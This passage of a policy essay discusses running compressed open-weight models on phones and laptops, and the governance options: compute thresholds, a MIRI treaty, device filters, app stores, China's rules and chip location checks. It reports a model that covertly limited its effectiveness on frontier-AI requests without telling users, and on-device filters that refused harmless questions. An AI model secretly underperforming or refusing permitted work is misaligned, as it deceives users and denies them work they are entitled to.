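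In one reported example, extra inference helped the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperform Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks. DeepSeek's model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. It is much too large for a phone, but a company or a well-funded group could run it without using DeepSeek's servers.

Ord has since become more doubtful about how much computing power will matter. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, an online discussion from February 2026, he expected the contribution of growing computation to AI progress to fall by roughly half. More chips would still help, but they would no longer be the main factor in which company leads. He expected the resulting slowdown to become noticeable from 2027. If he is right, controlling the largest clusters will also give governments less influence over who has the best models.

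Developers can also use long reasoning during training, and this could make open weights more important again. They have a model reason for longer, train a new model to give the improved answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. It had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, well above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, the level of a professional. Ord thinks it is unclear whether this would work as well for language models. If it did, much of the benefit would be stored in the weights, and anyone who downloaded them would get it without having to run the long reasoning.

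### What small models owe to large training runs

Local models are still trained in data centres. Training a 27-billion-weight model with the 5 × 10²⁴ operations assumed earlier would occupy about 6,500 H100 chips for a month at 30 percent of their peak speed. No group of phone owners could do this with their own devices. Control over large clusters therefore gives governments some influence over what future phones can run.

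Many small models also owe part of their ability to distillation from larger ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 reasoning model into several smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The distilled models scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion weights, 49.1 percent with 7 billion, and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion, the last not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it was distilled from could keep the same broad range of abilities.

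Distillation probably lets developers reach a given level of capability with several times less computation, but Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Leading companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would leave developers of small models with weaker models to distill from. Developers who want a model to reason well in many settings will probably still have to run large-scale training by trial and error, because copying another model's answers is not enough.

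The dependence is real, but it gives governments less control than it first seems to. Distillation itself takes little computation. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 27-billion-weight model on that much text would take about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly three days on eight H100s. Someone with an open-weight model and access to a stronger model's answers therefore doesn't need a large cluster. Restricting access to those answers is also difficult. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on the output of its Claude models.

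Even the original training run may be too small for existing rules. The assumed run for a 27-billion-weight model uses half the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. Training a model with 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²² operations, which some 60 H100s could complete in a month. A small company can rent that many. Sastry and colleagues want controls to cover only industrial-scale computing, so their proposal would probably exclude such a run. Stricter limits on clusters could slow the arrival of better local models, but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

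Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to bring risky abilities within reach of what they call "ungovernable" compute. They want governments and companies to use the large clusters to prepare defences before that happens. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that a leading developer could use its strongest model to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Even if the models were equally good, the developer could run far more copies than the attackers.

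A lead helps less where attack is easier than defence. A very capable biological model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one, so Pilz and colleagues also recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders. Companies with large clusters may not build defences unless governments pay for them, and some defences would need access to sensitive networks or people's private messages.

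## The case for local models as a protection against surveillance and concentrated power

Some civil-liberties campaigners, open-source companies and AI researchers see the loss of central control over AI as largely a benefit. A company that can monitor, change or withdraw a model has power over everyone who depends on it, and a government can use that power by ordering the company to act. People who run a model on their own device avoid much of this control.

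Supporters make four claims: local models keep prompts private, cannot be altered or withdrawn, reach people whom hosted services exclude, and spread power over AI more widely. Most supporters defend open-weight models in general, including those that need a server. Low-bit compression strengthens their case by letting people who own only a laptop or a good phone run larger models.

### Keeping prompts private

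Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning the next day's protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, the company receives her plans, and her government can demand them or a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. With a local model, her plans stay on her laptop.

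Companies do keep such records. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has caused real problems with customers.

The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, who have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. But Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need, so this work is not evidence that a phone model would be enough.

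A local model also protects only part of what a dissident does. Police who seize an unlocked phone can read any saved conversations, and an assistant that searches the web or sends e-mail leaves traces with other companies. A dissident can also get privacy without running the model on a personal device, by using an open-weight model that a trusted group runs on its own server. The privacy argument for local models is strongest for someone whose main fear is that an AI company will hand over or leak their prompts.

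### Models that nobody can withdraw or quietly change

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, because it saw no other way to comply. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards, but Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

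Two weeks later, the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic announced the return of Fable on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), after a shutdown of 18 days.

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, objected mainly to the lack of rules for such a shutdown. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026), he called for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent review. A government could meet these demands for better control of hosted models without anyone running a model at home. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

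A provider can also change a model without telling its users. Anthropic stated in the technical document it published with Fable that the model would identify requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without notifying the user. Readers of the document knew about the policy but could not tell when it was affecting their own answers. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) recorded on 11 June.

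Nobody can remotely change a downloaded file in this way. Its owner can confirm that the file is unchanged by computing a short digital fingerprint and comparing it with the original's. This check does not reveal what the developer trained into the file. If Alibaba had trained Qwen to avoid a political subject, for example, Bonsai would probably avoid it too.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says one benefit of open weights is a dependable base that providers cannot change or withdraw. It also warns that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Both follow from the permanence of released weights, so a developer can't offer the benefit without accepting the risk.

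During those 18 days, a local model could have replaced Fable for simpler work, but not for work that needed one of the strongest models available. Local models therefore protect people best when a small model can do their tasks.

### People whom hosted services leave out

The June order made nationality a condition of access. *Model Panic* (2026), from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not build on technology that Washington can turn off. The day after the shutdown began, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a powerful open-weight model that anyone could download without proving their citizenship.

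Payment requirements also keep people from using hosted models. Gladstein points out that the best ones usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people don't have. Subscribers also face price rises. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, from Mozilla's AI company, recommends running models locally after jumps of "9x and 27x" in the coding assistant Copilot's rates for its top models. A local model has no fee per answer, though its owner still pays for the device and the electricity.

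A local model also works without an internet connection. InternetUA's *Ваш смартфон може стати ШІ-сервером* (2026), a guide for Ukrainian readers, lists this among the main advantages of AI on a phone. The user needs a connection only once, to download the file, but the downloaded model has no information about later events.

One objection is that people without a bank card or a reliable connection rarely own the latest iPhone. Bonsai 27B needs a phone with 12 GB of memory. InternetUA gives a minimum of 6 GB for any useful model and 8 GB for one with 7 or 8 billion weights.

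Compression would let more people run local models, though not equally well. An ordinary 4-bit build of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 4.5 GB, while a build at 1.125 bits per weight would take 1.1 GB. The smaller build would fit on a phone with 6 GB of memory even if an app could use only half of it. Cheaper phones would still run weaker models, and run them more slowly.

Setting up a local model also takes some skill. Users have to choose a model that fits their device, a compressed version of it, and software to run it. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* (2026) admits that hosted AI is winning because it is easier to use, and describes the company's plan to make open tools equally easy to use.

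### Who would gain power

The computer scientist Colin Raffel connects local models to the future of work in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, an essay dated June 2025 that cites a post from April 2026. When an employer replaces a worker with a hosted model, money that used to pay the worker goes to the AI company. Raffel fears this will concentrate wealth and power in a few firms.

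Raffel recognises that running the model locally would not save the worker's job, because the employer could still replace them. He therefore proposes models that learn one person's style, knowledge and preferences. If employers could use such a model only by working with its owner, the owner would be more valuable to them. But the model would need strong protection against theft, and many employers already hold years of their staff's e-mails and documents, which they might use to train a similar model.

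Access to the strongest models already gives some organisations an advantage. Before the shutdown, Anthropic had offered an early version of Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Krikorian says the model helped the Firefox team fix 271 bugs in a single release. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, accepts that this restriction may have been right at first, but warns that if such restrictions last, a few companies and government agencies will decide who benefits from AI.

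Open-weight models could weaken that advantage. R Street reports that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to those of Mythos by having several older open-weight models work on the same software in parallel. This is encouraging for smaller organisations, but flaws are easier to find in software where someone has already found some.

Some large companies also support open weights because they expect to gain commercially, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. In 2026 more than 150 companies, including Meta and IBM, signed a letter arguing that open-weight models would increase competition and give Americans more control over their technology. Microsoft (2026) published the letter, and the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run such models, promoted it.

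Local models could also move power from hosting companies to the makers of operating systems. InternetUA notes that phone users have no direct access to Apple's and Google's built-in models. If most people use the built-in assistant, local AI could leave them dependent on an even smaller group of companies.

Mozilla wants to prevent this with interchangeable models and software that no single company controls. That would help more on computers than on phones, where the platform owner can still reject an app.

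Users of local models also depend on whoever trains new ones. Raffel worries that rising costs will make companies less willing to give models away, and wants governments to fund public ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and R Street says that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. If new releases stopped, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated.

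### Idle devices as a national resource

Researchers at Stanford's Hazy Research group support local models for a different reason. In November 2025, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, argued that the chips in Americans' laptops and phones are an underused national asset. They measure how much useful AI work a country can do with a simple formula:

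gross domestic intelligence = intelligence per watt × min(power available, power the chips can use)

Intelligence per watt is the amount of useful output a country's models and chips produce from a given amount of power. The amount of power a country can use for AI is limited by its supply of chips or its supply of electricity, whichever is smaller. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, partly because of export controls. The United States has the chips, but power lines and grid connections for new data centres take years to build.

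Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that personal devices would add 30 to 40 percent to American inference capacity. They count 70 to 80 million American computers with suitable chips. These computers could add capacity even when data centres are short of power. Suppose American data-centre chips could use 100 units of power, but the grid can deliver only 80. Adding more chips to the data centres would not help, but laptops using another 28 units from household sockets would raise the total to 108, an increase of 35 percent.

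Dunnmon and colleagues also estimate that total output on simple questions would rise two- to fourfold. By their formula, a 35 percent increase in power would account for only part of this, and intelligence per watt would have to rise by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. Most of that rise would come from giving easy questions to small models. But data centres could do the same, and Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge that data-centre chips run the same models at least 1.4 times as efficiently. Only the 30 to 40 percent increase in power depends on personal devices, and it would require people to use their devices much more than they do now.

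The policy they support is a mixture of local and hosted AI. Software on the device would answer easy questions and send hard ones to a data centre. To encourage this, they propose:

- tax breaks for companies that move inference to users' devices
- privacy rules that favour local inference
- government purchasing that prefers it where possible
- incentives for American laboratories to develop open models
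- continued export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

This programme would give users less independence than Gladstein or Mozilla want. Hard questions would still go to a provider, and whoever wrote the sorting software would decide which questions left the device. Dunnmon and colleagues also count American dominance of operating systems as a national strength, but that dominance worries people who want power spread more widely. Their proposal is compatible with strict control of large clusters, because it treats chips as scarce and worth restricting abroad.

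### Defending the places where harm occurs

Despite these benefits, people may still use local models to cause harm. Many supporters argue that society should protect the likely targets instead of trying to keep models away from attackers.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of this idea, defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability, taking as fixed how widely that ability has spread. Society can try to prevent a harmful use, block its effects or repair the damage. With e-mail fraud, for example, prosecutions might deter some criminals, banks could delay suspicious payments, and insurance could compensate victims. All three would work the same way whether the fraudster ran a model on a phone or used a hosted one.

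The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and restated the case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that restricting access relies on a single barrier, which may fail suddenly if models become cheaper to train. Keeping that barrier in place would also require ever stricter controls over what people may publish, build and research.

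Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. Such tools have far outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and could test them more thoroughly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the early internet is a less reassuring example, since teenagers could take down major websites before defences improved. They expect that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

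They also concede that building resilience takes money and cooperation between many organisations, which the US government has handled badly. For example, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, according to the Stimson Center. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". Resilience may be the better long-term policy, but people are already running powerful models before the defences it assumes are in place.

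### How much time society has to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences, since they can't keep a fixed level of ability scarce forever. It resembles the "critical period" of Pilz and colleagues, but Toner's buffer begins as soon as experts can clearly forecast the ability. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer, as can short delays before developers release open-weight models.

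AISI has measured part of this buffer for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short security tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The tests did not include active defenders, and AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos made in April.

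Four to seven months is a short time to fix the world's software. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, but developers had fixed only 97 (6 percent), according to Krikorian. That was less than two months after Anthropic announced the early version of Mythos, so more fixes were probably on the way. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) finds that new models have made it much faster to discover flaws, but not to fix them.

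GLM-5.2 is far too large for a phone, so the gap AISI measured applies to attackers who can use a server. People with only a phone will have to wait longer for the same ability. Low-bit compression shortens that extra wait and could increase the number of attackers. Defenders still have little reason to relax during the wait, because the best-equipped attackers will not be using phones.

### Where attackers keep the advantage

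Krikorian argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders because there are more of them and they coordinate better. That may be true of widely used software with an active team behind it, but it is less convincing for a small hospital with no security staff, or for biological weapons, where defence may be harder than attack.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that a capable model on local hardware would be an ideal assistant for a group seeking weapons of mass destruction, because no provider could detect the group's requests or enforce safeguards. The privacy that protects Gladstein's dissident would also protect this group, and a local model cannot reliably tell them apart.

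Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. This is a good reply as long as the requirements other than instructions remain hard to meet and the checks cover every supplier. It would be weaker if a model could help people with the practical work or show them how to avoid the checks.

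The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a model's abilities, likely users and setting of use with society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared country and too dangerous in a less prepared one, but a developer can't keep published weights inside one country's borders.

Toner is not sure that adaptation will work, because several dangerous abilities could arrive within a few years and leave too little time to prepare for any of them. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. For dangerous new abilities, Toner supports keeping the strongest models private for months or years before equivalent open models appear. Toner therefore disagrees with supporters of tighter control mostly about how long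 to restrict access and what to do in that time.

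## The case for moving control to the release of weights, the device and the chip

No hosting company can monitor a local model, so people who want some control over misuse would place it with developers before they publish weights, with the companies behind operating systems and app stores, or in the chips. Hardly anyone argues for all three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty that limits training, some American lawmakers want to trace exported chips, and Apple already filters the model it builds into its phones.

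### Holding back the weights

Only the developer can keep a model off private devices altogether, and only before it releases the weights. It can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. A developer today could offer a model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, which would give defenders the head start that Toner wants.

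A developer can also set a level of danger in advance and withhold any model that reaches it. With open weights, the test has to cover what a hostile user could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy was still weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level, so the company released the models.

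A careful developer deciding whether to release the weights of a 54 GB model has to assume that the model will end up on phones. Anyone can shrink it afterwards with low-bit compression, as PrismML did with Alibaba's model, so its original size won't restrict it mainly to people with expensive hardware.

A company that withholds a model keeps its abilities scarce only until another company publishes one as good. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, so withholding a model for a year might keep its abilities scarce for only about half that time.

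### A treaty to limit training

An international agreement could bind the developers who would otherwise publish weights anyway. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries could join later. The agreement is meant to prevent AI that far exceeds human ability, which MIRI expects would end in catastrophe. It is not meant to stop fraud or disinformation, but its limits would also cover many of the models that people might later compress for a phone.

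The agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require developers to report any training run above 10²² operations and get approval for it from American and Chinese inspectors. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. The table applies these limits to three runs estimated earlier.

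| Training run | Operations | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling a stronger model's answers into one with 27 billion weights | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| Training 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²² | Inspectors must approve |
| Training 27 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Nobody could legally train a successor to Qwen3.6 27B at that scale. Developers could still distill existing models, but they would run out of stronger ones to copy.

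Owners would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit equals roughly 50 to 160 such PCs. At 30 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about three and a half weeks to perform 10²² operations and nearly seven years to perform 10²⁴. The limit would not affect households, but it would make training a large model in secret very slow.

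The draft restricts publication mainly through its rules on research. Governments could not conduct, share or allow prohibited research, which might include training methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". PrismML's compression would probably be allowed because it reduces the resources needed to run a finished model, not to develop one, but a method for training good low-bit models from the start might be prohibited. MIRI's summary describes no separate ban on publishing the weights of a model that inspectors have approved, and no measure that would remove Bonsai from a phone.

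The agreement would therefore delay better local models, a serious loss for people who want them for harmless purposes. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it soon. It suggests they start by tracking chips within their own borders, sharing some information and researching ways to verify each other's promises.

### Filters in the phone's own model

A phone maker can put filters around the model it supplies. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, describes filters that check everything that goes into the model, including the app's instructions and the user's prompt. They then check the answer, in case a cleverly worded prompt has got through. If either check finds harmful content, the app receives an error. The model, which had about 3 billion weights at the time, ran on the device, so Apple could block a request without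 a person or a server reading it.

Apple supports the filters with contracts. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a clause that requires developers who use Apple's model to follow its acceptable-use rules and "maintain reasonable guardrails". The terms for Apple's AI features also let it restrict or end a person's access for abusive, fraudulent or illegal use. Apple can consider how often the person uses a feature and the complexity and patterns of their requests. It thus claims some of the powers of a company that hosts a model, even over features that run on the phone.

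Google does something similar on Android. Apps reach its built-in model, Gemini Nano, through a system service that filters requests and answers and limits how much each app can use the model.

These filters can block harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer building a camping assistant reported that the filters blocked more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water. Another developer found that a test version refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. Apple fixed that error in a later test version, and an employee recommended a looser setting for summarising text.

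One developer in the thread was considering switching to a downloaded model whenever Apple's model refused a request. Apple's filters cover only its own model, so making them stricter gives people more reason to use a different model.

Low-bit compression could make the built-in model good enough that fewer people look for alternatives. Apple was reportedly in early talks with PrismML in July and had not commented (Constantin, 2026, *Apple eyes PrismML’s on-device AI for the iPhone*). PrismML's chief executive had told CNBC about Apple's interest (Hall, 2026, *PrismML releases Bonsai 27B*). Bloomberg's Apple reporter, Mark Gurman, doubted that a deal would follow (Gizchina, 2026, *Mark Gurman Pours Cold Water on Apple acquiring PrismML*).

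The built-in model is also more convenient. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* argues that limited memory and bandwidth make it impractical for most apps to download and run a model with billions of weights. Five apps with their own copies of Bonsai would take up almost 20 GB of storage, while all of them could share one model supplied by Apple. Most people will probably use the model that comes with the phone, and Apple's filters will apply to them, but someone who wants to avoid the filters needs only one app with a different model.

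### Apps that bring their own model

Apple helps developers make such apps. In June 2026, it announced Core AI, a set of tools for running a developer's own models on its devices (Apple, 2026). It also offers open-weight models prepared for these tools, including versions of Qwen and Mistral (*Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI*, 2026). InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reports that Core AI can quantize models and supports some with up to 70 billion weights. Even at 1.125 bits per weight, a model that size would take 9.8 GB, so it would suit a Mac better than an iPhone.

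Apple nevertheless has several ways to stop an app that loads a downloaded model. Under its developer agreement, Apple decides at its sole discretion which iPhone apps to distribute through its store. Other parts of the agreement are less clear about models:

- Apps may not download executable code. Weights are data that an app's existing code reads, so this ban probably doesn't cover them.
- Apps may not add features through outside channels without Apple's approval. Apple could perhaps apply this rule to an app that fetches models from Hugging Face.
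- Extra files that an app downloads through Apple's own background system must meet the store's review guidelines.
- Developers may not use Apple's software in ways they know, or should know, will generate unlawful or harmful content.

In practice Apple allows at least some of these apps, since Bonsai 27B runs on iPhones through Locally AI. Apple could tighten its rules without a new law, for instance by requiring every app that loads a model to include a filter. According to AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026), Apple added a paragraph to its safety guidelines in June on developers' responsibility for content that breaks those guidelines.

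When Apple reviews an app, it learns what the app can do, but not what users will later ask the model. Removing the app from the store would stop new downloads and updates, but would not by itself delete the app, or a model file, from phones that already have them.

Google's Play store also bans apps from downloading executable code from elsewhere and requires AI apps to let users report offensive output. But Android users can install apps from outside the store. In August 2025 Google announced that the developers of those apps would have to verify their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. Verification lets Google identify an app's developer but not the models that people later load into the app.

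The gap is larger on computers, and even Apple lets developers distribute Mac apps outside its store.

### China's registration rules

China's government uses app stores and AI providers to enforce its rules on content. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public is responsible for what the model produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures make no exception for models that run on a device, so a phone maker with a built-in assistant has the same duties as a chatbot company.

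Official technical guidance from February 2024 says that companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, plus a second set of at least 500 that the model ought to refuse. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the second set. To pass, a phone maker would have to train the model to refuse such questions, add a filter, or do both.

App stores in China help keep unregistered services away from the public. Shortly before the 2023 measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI, and check how it labels that content.

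But the 2023 measures do not apply to people who use a model without offering it to the public. Someone in China who downloads Bonsai and runs it privately on a laptop is not a provider, though other laws still apply to what they write and publish. Registration gives the government control over the AI most people find on their phones, but much less over a model file a skilled user gets from abroad.

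### Locating and limiting data-centre chips

American proposals for controls in chips aim mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with a way to detect whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

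The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, lawmakers were considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

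A location check can rely on the fact that signals take time to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 km of cable away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in another device closer to the server.

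In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the only evidence is Foster's account.

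Inspections would avoid the technical problem, but Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the act calls for "periodic" visits, not surprise ones. An owner who knew the date could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

A location check does not show how a chip is being used. Researchers at RAND described two stronger controls in 2024. In one, called offline licensing, the chip stops working after a set amount of use unless its owner obtains a new digital licence. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so nobody can assemble a large training cluster from small batches of chips. MIRI's draft agreement would go further by requiring monitored data centres to show that their chips are not being used for prohibited training or research.

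### Why phones and PCs are different

Phones already contain much of the technology that these controls need. An iPhone stores secret keys in protected hardware, starts only with software that Apple has signed, and lets its owner lock it remotely. Apple could probably add a location check more easily than Nvidia could.

A location check could reveal that a data-centre chip had been smuggled into the wrong country, but it would not reveal that someone was using Bonsai on a phone to write fraudulent e-mails, since the phone may be in the country where its maker sold it. Restricting connections between chips would not help either, because the phone runs the model alone.

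A licence that limited the amount of computation would also fail to single out chatbots. At 11 tokens per second, Bonsai performs about 0.6 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the rate the same phone reaches when it processes a prompt. A limit low enough to stop the chatbot would probably stop games and video editing too.

A useful control on phones would have to recognise the model or assess the text it produces. Apple could send out an update that refuses to load any file whose digital fingerprint, as described earlier, is on a list of banned models, but changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. A more sophisticated check could look for weights that resemble those of a banned model, but an app could scramble the file and unscramble it only in memory. Assessing the text would be harder still, because a chatbot's calculations look much like those used for speech recognition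 or photo editing until the app turns the results into words.

Manufacturers would also have to deal with the tens of millions of suitable computers that people already own. Software updates could reach many of them, but owners can decline an update or, on most PCs, install a different operating system. A requirement on new chips wouldn't cover today's machines, which are already fast enough to run Bonsai and would stay in use for years.

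The Chip Security Act avoids these problems because it would apply only to advanced AI chips that are exported or that change hands abroad. It would not affect how an American uses a computer at home.

### Privacy, competition and the freedom to run any program

Any device that checked how its owner used a model would raise an old privacy problem. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against known images of child abuse before the phones uploaded them to its servers. Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and twelve other security specialists argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that governments could make such a system search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. A check on AI conversations would be more intrusive, since it would have to interpret what people wrote instead of matching known pictures.

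Supporters could reply that a device can block a request without telling anyone. For software that detects nudity in pictures, Apple's developer agreement already forbids apps from sending the results off the device. A filter that reports nothing would protect Gladstein's dissident more than a hosted service does. But it would be much weaker than provider monitoring, because nobody would suspend a persistent user or alert the police, and the user could keep rephrasing a request until it worked.

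The competition objection is that companies that decide which models may run can favour their own. Apple's tools now let developers choose models from rivals such as Anthropic and Google. This reduces the worry for large rivals, but not for someone who publishes a small open-weight model. Regulators can also force platforms to admit competitors. Since March 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple still runs basic checks on the apps in those stores, but it has less power to exclude both rivals and dangerous models from them.

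Defenders of open computing object that people should be free to run any program on a machine they own. Researchers who test models for flaws rely on this freedom, as do small developers who cannot wait for a platform's approval. One reply is that a filter requirement for phone apps would take little more freedom from iPhone owners, who have lived with Apple's restrictions for years. That reply does not apply to PCs, where people expect to install what they like and a model runs faster and for longer.

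If a government put controls only on phones, wrongdoers such as fraud gangs could easily avoid them by buying a laptop. The controls might still prevent some harm, because a teenager who wants help harassing a classmate may give up when the phone's assistant refuses.

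## How much ability survives at one or two bits per weight

Controls on phones and laptops are worth debating only if compressed models are capable enough to matter. In PrismML's own tests, the 1-bit build that fits on an iPhone fails about 60 percent more often than the uncompressed model. The newer ternary builds perform much closer to the original, but they are too big for a phone with 12 GB of memory. Compression also reduces ability in ways that standard tests don't detect, especially in long tasks and probably in recalling less common facts.

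### How a weight becomes −1, 0 or +1

A ternary model replaces every weight with a product of two numbers:

weight ≈ scale of its group × code, where the code is −1, 0 or +1

Suppose a group contains four weights: 0.9, −0.1, −0.6 and 0.3. A common method uses their average size, ignoring signs, as the scale, which here is 0.475. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1 gives +1, 0, −1 and +1. The model then calculates with 0.475, 0, −0.475 and 0.475. The largest weight has shrunk by almost half, and the smallest has become zero. A 1-bit model has no zero, so the −0.1 would become −0.475.

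Bonsai's 1-bit format uses 1.125 bits per weight and its ternary format uses at least 1.71, including the scaling factor that each group of 128 weights shares.

The codes also simplify the arithmetic. A processor normally multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With ternary weights, it can add the inputs whose code is +1, subtract those whose code is −1, skip the rest and multiply once by the scale. Dade, Morri and colleagues (2026), in *Litespark Inference For CPUs*, use this to speed up ternary models on ordinary processors. But they store each code in 8 bits because the processor instructions they use work on 8-bit numbers, so they lose much of the possible memory saving.

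Most ternary files involve a milder version of the same compromise. The table shows how different ways of packing the codes affect a model with 27.3 billion weights.

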